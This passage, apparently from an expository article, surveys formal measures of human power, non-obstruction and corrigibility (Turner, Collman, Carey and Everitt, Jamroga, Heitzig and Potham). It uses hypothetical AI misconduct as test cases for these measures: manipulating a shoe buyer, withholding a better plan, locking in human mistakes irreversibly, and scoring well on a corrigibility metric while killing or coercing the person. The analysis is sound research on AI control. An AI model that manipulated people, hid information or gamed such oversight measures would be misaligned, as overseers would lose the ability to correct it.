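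Manipulation is another reason to account for human limits. Turner imagines asking an AI to help him buy shoes. If he would end up with blue shoes whatever his preferences, the AI is probably manipulating him, and so obstructing him for most of the preferences he might have had. A buyer with an optimal policy would see through every sales trick and always get the shoes she wanted, so an analysis that assumed optimal buyers could never detect the manipulation.

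Later formal work also makes the verdict depend on the human. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse non-obstruction, as a way of formalising human control, alongside a property they call shutdown instructability. One of their examples is a chatbot trained to keep users talking for as long as possible. They call a user "vigilant" if he asks the chatbot to shut down whenever, given what he knows, he can expect to be better off without it. A shutdown-instructable chatbot must ensure that the user is vigilant, shut down when he asks, and never make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would leave him worse off than a neutral level.

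Carey and Everitt prove that such a system never has a negative expected value for the user. They stress that the property belongs to the AI and the human jointly, so a chatbot can have it with one user but not another. A confused user could still be vigilant by always asking the chatbot to shut down, but then he would get no use out of it. Their definition makes the AI responsible, because it excludes any policy that leaves the user unable to recognise when to stop.

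The comparison also depends on what happens if the AI stays off. If people would otherwise switch on another system that destroyed the world, an AI that killed everyone would count as non-obstructive. Turner said people should interpret the "off" case reasonably, as what the designers would achieve with their own abilities over a limited period, such as a month.

### When people make mistakes

Joe Collman raised the more serious problem that non-obstruction seems to go wrong whether pol is too generous or realistic. If pol is too generous, the test assumes that people pursue their goals more skilfully than they really do. An AI could then pass with a policy that works out well if people are that skilful and is disastrous if they aren't. For example, if the evaluators assumed that everyone could factor 600-digit numbers, the AI could pass while locking people in cells that open only when someone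 enters a prime factor of such a number.

Now suppose that pol is realistic and includes the mistakes people would make without the AI. Collman worried that people may become very good at achieving goals and still aim at the wrong one. In his example, people rush to rebuild the world as a utopia for fans of 1980s hairstyles and later regret it. This result is poor for most goals but excellent for someone who really does want that utopia. Because non-obstruction protects every goal in S separately, the AI would have to do at least as well for that person as the mistake would have done.

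A simpler version has two goals, P and Q. People don't yet know which they want, and for a long time they would act the same way for either. Their present plan is ideal for Q but gets only 40% of what is possible for P. The AI knows a plan that gets 99% for Q and, say, 95% for P.

| | Result for P | Result for Q |
|---|---|---|
| People's own plan, with the AI off | 40% | 100% |
| The AI tells them about the better plan | 95% | 99% |
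| Does non-obstruction allow it? | Yes | No |

Anyone unsure which goal she had would want to hear about the better plan. But telling her would lower the result for Q by one percentage point, so a strictly non-obstructive AI would have to keep quiet. Collman added that the AI might even take irreversible steps to lock in the original mistake, because people who discovered it would change course, lowering the result for Q.

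Collman considered comparing the AI's effects with what people would achieve if they knew everything the AI knows. This would remove the AI's reason to hide information. But people don't know everything the AI knows, so the comparison overstates what they can achieve, and Collman concluded that it brings back the first problem.

Turner disagreed about how often such cases would arise, since he expected people without the AI to find reasonable ways of pursuing most goals. He also said that Collman was treating non-obstruction as a rule for an AI to follow, whereas Turner had meant it as a way of understanding why corrigibility is valuable. He conceded that nobody can write down a human's policy function. He added that if people are bad at pursuing their goals, an AI that lets them correct it won't produce good outcomes either.

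Collman answered that even Turner's example of giving people money relies on their competence. If people want to minimize a quantity but a bug in their software maximizes it, extra money would only help them increase it faster.

Turner and Collman agreed that the strict definition had a problem, and Turner suggested allowing a small margin. An AI might, for instance, have to preserve at least 98% of what people would have achieved without it, for every goal in S. In the example with P and Q, the AI could then reveal the better plan, because the result for Q falls only to 99%. It could also encourage people to think for a few thousand years before committing to a goal, since Collman guessed that the delay would reduce what they achieved by less than 2%. He thought a margin would deal with the likely cases, but he didn't know how to calculate how large it should be for a given set of goals.

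The margin doesn't help if pol assigns people better policies than they would actually follow. If evaluators assumed optimal policies, an AI that locked a very patient person in a keypad cell would pass the 98% test, because typing the right code would reduce what she could achieve by well under 2%. Small losses can also add up. If people switched on 35 systems in turn and each preserved 98% of what they could have achieved just before, they would end up with less than half of what they could have achieved at the start. Turner acknowledged a related problem in his exchange with Collman, saying that a group of systems, each non-obstructive by itself, might together push the world in a bad direction.

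## Counting only policies that are simple or cheap to find

To calculate $\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}$, we have to predict exactly what an agent would do for every goal. We could instead keep the maximum in POWER but take it over a smaller set of policies, Π:

$$\text{POWER}^{\Pi}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}V_R^{\pi}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\Big]$$

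If Π contains every policy, this is ordinary POWER. Ideally, Π would contain only the policies that the agent could find and carry out. Several researchers have proposed ways to identify such policies, though mostly for other purposes.

### Policies a person could think of

Turner used a restricted set of this kind in a 2021 post, *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*. He wanted to measure how far an AI system lets a person change it. In his model, a human and an AI act at the same time, and their actions can change each other's policies as well as the state. For example, a command typed at a terminal might replace the AI's policy.

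Turner writes $\Pi^{\text{human}}$ for the set of policies that are "cognitively accessible" to the human. The policy-modification corrigibility of an AI that has policy $\pi^{AI}_t$ at time t is

$$\max_{p(\Pi^{\text{human}})} I\big(\pi^{H}_t;\,\pi^{AI}_n \,\big|\, s_t,\pi^{AI}_t\big).$$

Here $\pi^H_t$ is the human's policy now, $\pi^{AI}_n$ is the AI's policy at a later time $n$, and $s_t$ is the current state. The formula adapts empowerment by replacing the distribution over actions with one over the human's accessible policies. It measures how much we could learn about the AI's later policy from the human's policy.

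If each human policy always has the same result, this measure is the logarithm of the number of different AI policies the human can bring about. A terminal that lets her install any of eight policies gives 3 bits. If the AI kills her before she reaches the terminal, the measure is zero. An AI doesn't score higher for jumping left whenever she does, because its policy of copying her never changes.

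Turner doesn't say how to decide which policies are accessible. A commenter, tailcalled, thought this would be very hard. He imagined a human locked in a box with a computer that gives full control over the AI's policy but needs a password. Entering the password would give the human enormous influence, so the AI counts as highly corrigible. We probably want to leave the policy of entering the password out of $\Pi^{\text{human}}$, but tailcalled didn't see an easy way to do it.

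The locked cell shows why it is hard to decide which policies to count. Suppose the terminal has a six-digit password, the prisoner gets one attempt, and the password is 482913. She could easily think of typing 482913 and do it, but the same is true of 482914. We would be using our own knowledge of the password if we removed only the policy of typing 482913, and if we removed every policy of typing a particular code, we would leave out things she can plainly do.

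Removing some of the codes without looking at the password doesn't work either. If we leave m of the million codes in the set, the best policy in it succeeds with probability m/1,000,000, averaged over all possible passwords. But she has only one attempt, so her real chance is one in a million. The measure is therefore right only if m = 1. With a thousand codes in the set, it overstates her chance a thousandfold, because the best policy enters the correct code whenever it is among the thousand, and she can't tell which one that is.

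We get a better answer if the set contains only policies such as "type a random code and, if it works, install the third AI policy". The AI's corrigibility is then three millionths of a bit if its current policy isn't one of the eight available. But to get this answer, we first had to use her ignorance of the code to decide which policies to include.

Another problem is policies that the human could follow but wouldn't. Turner says that persuasion doesn't reduce corrigibility, since people presumably have accessible policies that ignore it "if they put their mind to it". A person who could resist a sales pitch but never does therefore counts as fully in control. In tailcalled's more extreme example, an AI offers to do whatever you ask if you enter its eternal torture chamber. Hardly anyone would accept, but the AI scores highly because the measure assumes whichever distribution of human policies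 gives the most influence.

Turner replied that he was exploring what corrigibility is and wasn't proposing a way to achieve it. In his post, he says the measure would not be safe for a smart AI to optimise. He also notes that it ignores what the human loses in getting a correction made. An AI could score highly by killing her just before it made the change she had asked for.

### Grading policies by their cost

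Joe Collman suggested replacing the set of accessible policies with a more continuous measure of accessibility. A policy's accessibility could be 1 divided by the expected cost of finding it and switching to it. Policies that take longer to find would be less accessible, as would those that require the agent to harm itself.

Suppose the keypad allows unlimited attempts and each one takes ten seconds. If N codes are equally likely and the prisoner tries them one by one, she needs (N+1)/2 attempts on average.

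| What she knows about the code | Possible codes | Average time to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 58 days |
| Which four digits it uses | 1,560 | 2 hours 10 minutes |
| That it is one of two codes | 2 | 15 seconds |
| The code | 1 | 10 seconds |

Graded accessibility can register small changes and, unlike a yes-or-no test, doesn't need a boundary somewhere in this table. Collman wanted it to detect manipulation that makes some policies harder for people to find without making them impossible. For example, an AI might move its off switch to the bottom of a long menu.

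He also suggested treating the search as part of the policy. The prisoner would first choose a policy of looking for a better policy, so its value would already reflect the effort of looking. This works well for the keypad with unlimited attempts, because each attempt takes time in the model. But with the guard, the prisoner searches in her head while she studies the wiring diagram, and an MDP normally treats thinking as instantaneous. We would have to add thinking to the model as an action that takes time, and specify how much of it she gets done in each step.

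Collman didn't give a formula for combining accessibility with value, and the simple reciprocal breaks down for a policy that takes no effort to find. He also objected that counting policies ignores how good they are. Suppose there are 10³⁰ good AI policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. An AI that lets people choose any of the good ones scores about 100 bits, and one that lets them choose only among the bad ones scores about 166. $\text{POWER}^{\Pi}$ avoids this problem because it averages how well the agent achieves its goals.

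### Strategies short enough to follow

*Natural Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2019) argues for a more precise limit, on the complexity of strategies, because people are bad at carrying out complex plans and unlikely to come up with them. For example, a railway ticket machine is practically useless if the only way to buy a ticket is too complicated for most customers. The paper adds this limit to ATL, the logic of what groups can achieve whatever everyone else does. The statement ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^≤k φ means that the group A can ensure φ with a strategy of complexity at most k.

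They write a strategy as a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The agent goes down the list and follows the first rule whose condition is true. The last rule always applies. A customer at the ticket machine could use this list:

1. If you have no ticket, have not selected one, have not paid and see no error, select a ticket.
2. If you have selected a ticket, pay.
3. Otherwise, wait.

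The complexity is the total number of symbols in the conditions, ignoring brackets. The first condition has four basic facts, four uses of "not" and three of "and", which makes 11. The second condition has one symbol, and the condition that always holds also counts as one, so the total is 13. A different list does the same job with a complexity of 5:

1. If you have paid, wait.
2. If you have a ticket, wait.
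3. If there is an error, wait.
4. If you have selected a ticket, pay.
5. Otherwise, select a ticket.

No strategy with a complexity of 4 gets the customer a ticket. Jamroga and colleagues suggest that game designers could likewise define a level's difficulty as the complexity of the simplest strategy that wins it. To support their way of counting, they cite psychological research in which people's difficulty with a concept was often proportional to the length of the shortest logical formula for it.

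The count leaves out the actions. If the model of the locked cell treats entering a code as a single action, the prisoner's strategy is "Always enter 482913". This strategy has one rule, whose condition always holds, so its complexity is 1, the lowest possible for a strategy with any rules.

We could make each key press a separate action and let the conditions refer to how many keys she has pressed. The code 482913 has six different digits, so she needs six rules and the complexity is 6. But if the code were 777777, she could use "Always press 7", which has a complexity of 1. With k = 5, she would count as able to open the door if the code were 777777 but not if it were 482913, even though she doesn't know the code in either case.

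The same limit can exclude things she knows how to do. Suppose her way out leads through thirty doors, and she has a ring of thirty labelled keys. She needs a separate rule for each key, so her policy has a complexity of at least 30, and a limit of 10 would exclude it. Counting the symbols in the actions as well wouldn't help, because a correct code is as long as an incorrect one.

In a similar case from Jamroga and colleagues, a robber enters a bank just as the bank sets the code of its safe to 0 or 1. If the code is 0, the strategy "Always try 0" opens the safe, and if it is 1, "Always try 1" does. Both have a complexity of 1. But before the robber goes in, he has no winning strategy of any length, because the two situations have the same description in the model and no condition can separate them. He therefore gains the ability to open the safe when the bank chooses a code, although he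 has learned nothing about the code.

A follow-up paper, *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, 2019), handles hidden information by letting the conditions refer only to what the agent knows. In its example, two robots catch car parts that arrive on two belts. One robot can see whether they are at the same belt, but not which belt it is at, so its rules can depend only on whether they are at the same belt.

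This makes every strategy uniform, but "Always enter 482913" was already uniform. By default, the logic also requires only objective ability, which the prisoner has. Jamroga and colleagues mention that one could instead require subjective ability, so that a strategy must work for every code she considers possible. That would exclude the lucky code for any k, so the length limit contributes nothing.

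A length limit can be useful in the guard example. Suppose we require one strategy that works on all million possible guards. Since the rules can't run a calculation, a natural strategy would have to list in its rules which gestures go with each wiring diagram. Unless the diagrams share some simple pattern, the list would be so long that any reasonable k would exclude the strategy.

But if we consider only the guard who is actually there, the strategy is just six gestures long and easily falls within the limit. The limit can also exclude calculations that the prisoner could do, such as factoring 8,633. Without a symbol for "smaller prime factor", a strategy that works for every product of two small primes could need a separate rule for each product.

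Jamroga and colleagues say that their limit measures how sophisticated a strategy is, not how hard it is to produce. The two can differ greatly. For example, a good Go player can carry out the ring attack on KataGo unaided, but finding the attack took a great deal of computing power.

A later version of the logic, in *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2025), also limits the resources that an agent's actions can use. Each agent has a supply that it can't refill, like the battery of a delivery drone, and each action uses a set amount of it. This rules out plans that the agent doesn't have enough energy to complete. But pressing the right key takes no more energy than pressing a wrong one, so any supply that lets the prisoner enter a code lets her enter the correct one.

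### How hard it is to look for a short strategy

A computer can easily check a short list of rules by deleting every transition that doesn't fit them and seeing whether the remaining ones always lead to the goal. Finding a list that works is difficult because there are so many possible lists.

Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, give an upper limit on their number. A strategy of complexity k has at most k rules, and each condition has at most k symbols. If there are v possible symbols and a possible actions, the number of strategies is at most proportional to

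$$v^{k^2}\,a^{k}.$$

With 13 symbols, five actions and k = 5, this is about 2 × 10³¹. The true number is lower, because the conditions share a total of k symbols, but it still grows exponentially with k.

The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a suitable strategy exists. In the second row, the conditions may refer to earlier events as well as the present state.

| Conditions may refer to | k fixed in advance | k given as part of the problem |
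|---|---|---|
| The present state only | Polynomial time | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| The past as well | In Δ₂ᴾ | In PSPACE |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the model. A problem is in Δ₂ᴾ if a computer could solve it in polynomial time using a device that instantly answered questions such as whether a logical formula has a solution. A Δ₂ᴾ-complete problem is among the hardest in Δ₂ᴾ. PSPACE problems need only polynomial memory but may take exponential time.

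These results are good for this field, where hidden information can make such questions impossible for any algorithm to answer. Jamroga and colleagues show that with natural strategies, hidden information usually makes the problem no harder. But adding chance can make it harder. Berthon and colleagues find that the problem is still Δ₂ᴾ-complete if each rule prescribes a definite action, but their best method for rules that choose actions at random may need exponential memory.

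*A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (Aruta, Malvone and Murano, 2024) describes the first software for the task, which starts with the smallest k and tries larger ones only if it finds no strategy. Its running time still grows exponentially with k. An agent who had to find the strategy herself could face the same search. A measure that counts her as able whenever a short strategy exists assumes that she has already completed that search.

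### Programs that work on a whole family of problems

Dima and Jamroga object that any fixed limit is arbitrary, since there is no clear reason why a recipe with 10 symbols should be simple enough for buying a coffee but one with 11 too complex. They propose limiting how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger. This requires a family of models, such as models of increasingly sophisticated coffee machines, rather than a single model.

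In this definition, a general strategy is a computer program that takes a complete description of one model in the family and the agent's observations so far, and outputs the agent's next action. The agents have "uniform" ability if a single set of programs, one per agent, achieves the goal in every model and runs within a chosen time limit, such as polynomial time.

Their example is an absurd coffee machine that makes n cups. Alice and then Bob take turns to request sugar or skip. The machine counts the requests and, if there were m, computes the mth Fibonacci number (in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each number from the third onwards is the sum of the previous two). It writes this number in binary, and each digit decides whether one cup gets sugar. Bob's cup depends on the last digit, so he gets sugar if the number is odd.

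Bob makes the final choice. Of any two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers, at least one is odd, so he can always get his sugar by choosing correctly between a request and a skip. If he calculates the Fibonacci number the most obvious way, the time he needs grows exponentially with n, but if he stores his intermediate results, it grows only in proportion to n. He could also notice that every third Fibonacci number is even and count in threes. The definition requires only that a fast program exists, so Bob has the ability even if he knows only the slow method.

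This does not rule out lucky codes, even though a finite program can't contain a separate answer for each of infinitely many keypads. In a family with one model for every possible code of every length, the program receives a complete description of each model, including the key presses that open the door. It can follow the transitions from the cell to the exit and read off the code. The prisoner therefore has uniform ability, although she has no such description.

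We can keep the code out of the description by adding a second player, who secretly chooses the code after the game begins. No program is then guaranteed to open the door, so the prisoner doesn't count as able to get out. But this is because a strategy must now work for every code she considers possible, and the result would be the same without the speed limit.

The speed limit does matter in a game that Dima and Jamroga use for their main proof. It starts with a logical formula such as

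(x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃).

An opponent secretly picks one of the two bracketed parts. The player then sets each variable in turn to true or false, knowing only which variable she is being asked about. She wins if one of her answers makes the chosen part true. Here, she can always win by setting x₁ and x₃ to true, since this makes both parts true.

Now take all the formulas for which some set of answers makes every part true. Each has a winning strategy, and trying every possibility would find it, but this takes exponential time. A polynomial-time program that won all these games could also be used to decide whether a given formula has a solution. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that, and most computer scientists believe there is none, a belief usually written P ≠ NP. If they are right, the player has no polynomial-time uniform ability, even though she has a winning strategy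 in every game.

The example of the prisoner and the guard requires this kind of limit. The winning answers follow from information the player has, but she may have no practical way to work them out.

Dima and Jamroga also define "adaptive" ability, which allows a separate program for each model. They have computer security in mind, where an attacker can prepare a new attack whenever the defenders change the key length, so he doesn't need one method that works for every length. But the definition doesn't limit how long the preparation takes. In the game with formulas, each program can contain the winning answers, so the player counts as able again without anybody having to find them.

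| Game | One fast program for the whole family? | A separate fast program for each model? |
|---|---|---|
| Keypad with the code in the description | Yes | Yes |
| Keypad with a secretly chosen code | No | No |
| Formulas that have a solution | No, if P ≠ NP | Yes |

Uniform ability therefore excludes some hard-coded answers, but only when the family of games is infinite. A program can store any finite number of answers in a table without breaking a limit on growth. Dima and Jamroga note that the two kinds of ability are the same when the family contains a single game. The prisoner is in one cell and has a few minutes before the guard walks away. Knowing whether some method would be efficient for ever larger guards doesn't help much in working out what she can do in that time.

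Checking for uniform ability is also harder than checking for a short strategy. Dima and Jamroga prove that no algorithm can check for uniform ability in every family of models. In their proof, the agent can only wait, and her goal is that a certain computer program never stops. The nth model contains the first n steps of that program. To decide whether she has the ability, we would have to decide whether the program runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide this for every program.

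### Taking the best of n attempts

Another possibility is to limit how many policies the agent can compare. Suppose it draws n policies independently from a base distribution μ, which represents the ideas that are likely to occur to it. It then follows the best one for its goal:

$$V^{(n)}_R(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n\sim\mu}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le n}V^{\pi_i}_R(s)\Big]$$

With n = 1, this is the average value of a policy drawn from μ. As n grows, it approaches the optimal value if μ gives the optimal policy a nonzero probability. Each extra draw raises it by no more than the previous draw did.

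In the candy example, two of the four policies lead to the candy, one to the chocolate and one to the hug. If all four are equally likely and the agent is very patient, its power at the start is 0.50 with one draw, 0.60 with two and 0.74 with ten, compared with a POWER of 0.75. In a problem this small, taking the best of ten random draws is almost as good as planning perfectly.

Suppose the prisoner with the guard draws random sequences of six gestures and tests each one in her head using the wiring diagram. If a sequence works, she uses it and goes to whichever place best suits her goal. Each draw succeeds with probability p = 1/1,000,000, so the chance that at least one of n draws works is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ.

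| Sequences tested | Chance of finding the right one | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.5000004 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5004 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.76 |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% | 0.91 |

A million draws don't guarantee success because some sequences come up more than once and others never do. If she worked through a list without repeating any sequence, a million tests would be enough.

This gives sensible results because she can test a sequence without using it, which she can't do at the keypad. If we drew a million codes there and took the best, we would again get a 63% chance of success, although she couldn't tell which code was right. To avoid this, we have to compare policies by their expected value given what she knows. All codes then have the same expected value, and her power is 0.5000004 however many she considers.

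### Who sets the limits?

Each of these corrections requires a choice that doesn't follow from the mathematics. For natural strategies, the choice is the complexity limit k, but the same k can be stricter in one model than in another. If the model of the ticket machine had a single symbol for "ready to select", the first rule in the longer list would have a complexity of 1 instead of 11. For computationally feasible strategies, someone has to choose the family of models and the speed limit. Dima and Jamroga leave the speed limit open, partly because advances such as quantum computers may change which calculations are practical.

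The number of draws, n, is easier to interpret. If the prisoner has five minutes and each test takes ten seconds, n is 30. Her chance of finding the right gestures is then 0.003%, assuming she picks sequences at random.

The base distribution can matter much more. If another prisoner understands brains, and one in a hundred of the sequences that occur to him would work, he has a 26% chance of succeeding with the same 30 tests. He needs 69 tests for an even chance, while she needs about 693,000.

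In 2026, Aruta and colleagues searched for natural strategies by using a large language model, Qwen3-32B, to suggest them, instead of going through every possible list of rules. A conventional program then checked each suggestion and accepted it only if it was certain to work. On a new set of 4,211 problems, the system reached 92% accuracy. It handled cases with up to 50 states, groups of up to 11 agents and limits as high as k = 100, where listing every strategy would be infeasible. Each problem had to be small enough to fit in full in the language model's input, so these results don't show how well the system would do with a detailed model of a person or a prison.

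Independent draws can also understate what an agent could find, because a real search often builds on partial success. Suppose a keypad allows unlimited attempts and clicks whenever a digit is correct. The prisoner can find the digits one at a time and needs at most 60 key presses. If she tried 60 random six-digit codes instead, her chance of finding the right one would be only 0.006%. The program that beat KataGo also began with a random network and improved through practice. Drawing random networks until one beat KataGo would almost certainly have failed.

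## Measures of power that model human error

Turner's $\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}$ needs predictions of how people would act, but he didn't specify where these should come from. A statistical model of how people choose, including how often they choose badly, could supply them. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) build such a model into a measure of power. They propose giving AI systems the task of increasing human power, so they need a measure that an AI system, which they call "the robot", can calculate from its own model of the world.

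### From goals to bits

In this measure, a goal is a set of states, such as all the final states outside the prison. The person gets a reward of 1 when she reaches a state in the set and 0 otherwise. No state in the set can lead to another, so she can collect the reward only once. Apart from discounting, the value of her policy is therefore the probability that it achieves the goal. The robot works out what she would do for each goal on a long list, rather than guessing which goal she has.

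The robot assumes that she sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise follows a Boltzmann policy, a random policy that picks better actions with exponentially higher probability. With goal g in state s, the probability that she takes action a is

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\nu\,\pi^0(a\mid s,g)+(1-\nu)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,g,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,g,a')}}.$$

Here ν is the probability that she follows her habits, and $\pi^0$ describes those habits, which include social norms. Q(s,g,a) is the value she expects from action a. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly she favours better actions. She picks at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best action when β is large. If she chooses between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, she picks the worse one 4.7% of the time at β = 3 and 0.09% of the time at β = 7. Heitzig and Potham suggest a β between about 3 and 7 for people who make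 mistakes between 0.1% and 5% of the time.

The values she expects depend on what she believes about everyone else. She has fixed beliefs about how other people will act, and she expects the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption for its effect on the robot, not for realism. Suppose the robot can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the robot hasn't committed to any response, both buttons look worthless to her, so she presses one at random. If it has committed to doing A after one button and B after the other, she knows which to press. The robot therefore has a reason to label the buttons, even though it doesn't know which task she wants.

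Finally, the robot estimates V(s,g), her actual chance of achieving goal g. It uses the policy it has predicted for her, but replaces her cautious beliefs with its own plans and its own predictions of other people. Her power is

$$W(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}V(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

If she can choose any one of k goals and be sure of achieving it, her power is log₂ k bits, which is also her empowerment. With two such goals, the sum is 2 and her power is 1 bit. The exponent ζ (zeta) matters when success is uncertain. Suppose she can choose which of two coins to toss, and each of the four possible results wins a different prize. She can get a 1/2 chance of any prize by choosing the right coin, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)^ζ. At ζ = 1 the sum is 2, so her power would still be 1 bit. At ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham use in their experiment, the sum is 1 and her power is 0 bits, the same as for someone who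 gets one certain outcome whatever she does.

With ζ = 2, the person with the two buttons has 1 bit of power if the buttons are labeled and she makes no mistakes. Without labels, she has a 1/2 chance of getting whichever task she wants, and her power is −1 bit. If the robot did task A without asking, her power would be 0 bits, which is higher than with unlabeled buttons.

In the locked-cell example, let each of the ten final states be a goal, and let p be the chance that the prisoner gets out when she wants to. She can always stay, so her power is log₂(1 + 9p²). This is 3.32 bits if she knows the code, about a hundred-billionth of a bit if she has to guess a six-digit code, and 0 if the door is welded shut. These values are sensible, but getting them requires the right value of p.

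### The Boltzmann model at the keypad

In the main version of the 2025 model, the person's expected values use the true transition probabilities. Suppose being outside is worth 1 and being inside is worth 0, and treat entering a code as a single action. The right code then has a value of 1, and the other 999,999 have a value of 0. If we ignore habits and discounting, she enters the right code with probability

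$$p=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+999{,}999}.$$

At β = 10, she enters the right code 2.2% of the time, because she is about 22,000 times as likely to enter it as any particular wrong one. This rises to half the time at β = 13.8 and 99.8% of the time at β = 20. A real prisoner who knew nothing about the code would succeed one time in a million, however rational she was.

The model assumes she can tell which code is best but sometimes slips. Wrong codes reduce her chance of entering the right one only because there are so many of them. The model therefore accounts for how rare a good option is, but not for how hard it is to discover. She would have the same chance of choosing the only dish she likes from a menu of a million clearly labelled dishes as she has of entering the right code on the keypad.

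A β of 10 may be too high for people. At β = 7, the top of the suggested range, her chance is 0.11%, which is about 1,100 times too high but still leaves her with almost no power. With a three-digit code, however, the same β gives her a 52% chance, when the real figure is 0.1%.

The answer also depends on whether the model treats a code as one action or as six key presses. In the six-press version, she makes a separate Boltzmann choice for each key. At the last key, the right digit is worth 1 and the other nine are worth 0, so she presses the right one with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+9)$. That probability is the value of getting the fifth key right, and the same calculation is repeated for each earlier key, back to the first.

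| β | Chance of entering the right code as one action | Chance with six separate key presses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.002% | 0.009% |
| 5 | 0.015% | 29% |
| 7 | 0.11% | 94% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

At each keypress she has to avoid only nine wrong digits, and the model assumes that she can sense which digit is right, as if the keypad clicked whenever she was about to press it. At β = 7, her power would be 3.2 bits, compared with 3.3 for a free person. The guard version gives the same numbers, with gestures in place of keys.

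Heitzig and Potham list missing information as one reason people fall short of the optimum, and they let β vary between states and goals. We could set β to 0 for a prisoner who doesn't know the code and raise it when she finds the slip of paper. This gives the right answer only because we have already worked out that she can't find the code.

### Adding what people can't see

A supplement to the 2025 paper extends the model to people who see only part of the state. A person's policy then depends on her memory of everything she has observed so far, and she averages each action's value over the states she considers possible. With a million equally likely codes, every code is worth one millionth to her. A Boltzmann policy gives equally valued actions equal probability, so whatever β is, she guesses at random and has a one-in-a-million chance of getting out. Splitting the code into six key presses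 doesn't change this, because all ten digits look equally good at each step.

This solves the problem for the keypad but not for the guard. The supplement assumes that people update their beliefs by the rules of probability, so a prisoner with the wiring diagram again counts as knowing the right gestures, and the results are again those in the table. The model gives her a 94% chance at β = 7 when each gesture is a separate action, even if the guard is about to walk away.

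Cautious beliefs about the robot help only when the robot operates the door. If the robot hadn't committed to opening for a particular code, the prisoner would expect the door to stay shut whatever she typed, and she would guess. In the main version, she responds to an ordinary lock's true behaviour, because her cautious beliefs cover only the robot. The model also assumes that she knows a code the robot has secretly fixed in advance, because the main version records the robot's commitments in the state, which she can see.

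### Deriving the formula from axioms

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham take as given a policy that specifies how people would act in each state with each goal. They no longer build one theory of human error into the measure, and the mixture of habit and Boltzmann choice moves to an appendix as an example of such a policy. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, also use people's current policy to measure empowerment.

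The 2026 measure starts with C(s,g), the person's ability to achieve goal g from state s. It is 1 if s already belongs to the goal and 0 if s is a final state outside it. Otherwise,

$$C(s,g)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(s',g)\big],$$

where γ is her discount rate and the average is over the next state s′, given the policies of everyone involved. C is therefore the probability that she will achieve the goal, reduced for delay. If the policy we supply makes the prisoner guess, her chance is one in a million with either the keypad or the guard. In this respect the measure is close to $\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}$.

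Individual power has the same form as before, log₂ Σ C(s,g)^ζ, but Heitzig and Potham now derive it from axioms. They require that:

- power treats all goals alike and rises when any goal becomes more achievable;
- a goal that is equally achievable in two situations doesn't affect which gives more power;
- adding an unreachable goal changes nothing;
- shifting some ability from a less achievable goal to a more achievable one increases power;
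- delaying all goals equally doesn't change how situations rank;
- in two unrelated problems that a person faces together, her powers add up.

Requiring that goals be treated alike and separately leads to a sum over goals, in which unreachable goals contribute 0. The condition about delay then forces each term to be a power of C, and the preference for reliable success makes the exponent ζ greater than 1. The logarithm comes from combining unrelated problems, because it turns the product of their numbers of options into a sum. If one problem offers two sure options and another offers eight, there are 16 combinations, which is 1 + 3 = 4 bits.

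The axioms allow a whole family of formulas for C, and Heitzig and Potham say that they picked the simplest on pragmatic grounds. The axioms also don't fix ζ. The paper's main argument for ζ = 2 is that it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who fully controls which of k outcomes happens then scores log₂ k, and one who faces k equally likely outcomes that she can't influence scores −log₂ k.

The axioms don't require the human policy to be realistic. A policy that always enters the right code satisfies them, and so does one that guesses. The proofs therefore establish how to calculate power from the chances of success, but not whether those chances are right.

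### What the robot would do

To decide how to act, the robot combines the power of different people. Write I for a person's individual power. In the 2026 version, the combined power of everyone at a given moment is

$$P=-\log_2\sum_{\text{people}}2^{-\xi I}.$$

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how much extra weight the formula gives to the people with the least power. Suppose three people have one bit of power each, and ξ = 1. If one of them loses her last choice, a gain to only one of the others can't make up for it, however large, but large enough gains to both can. If there were a thousand others with one bit each, ξ would have to be about 10 to rule out any such trade.

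The robot then favours actions that lead to more combined power over the long term. It doesn't always take the highest-scoring action, partly because the score may leave out something important about power. Heitzig and Potham work out what such a robot would do in several small mathematical models.

In one example, a person gives a robot an order but asks for the wrong thing 10% of the time. A robot that assumed people never made mistakes would have no reason to ask her to confirm. If the robot does ask once, it does the wrong thing only when she errs twice in a row, which happens 1% of the time. But each question takes time. At a discount rate of 0.99, the robot should ask for confirmation twice according to the 2025 paper, but only once according to the 2026 paper, whose formula also discounts the time spent on the final, successful round of questions.

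Another result is that if the robot can make a binding commitment to any policy at the start, and a perfectly rational person knows what it has ruled out, its best option is to commit to the policy it would have followed anyway. The person can then plan around that policy.

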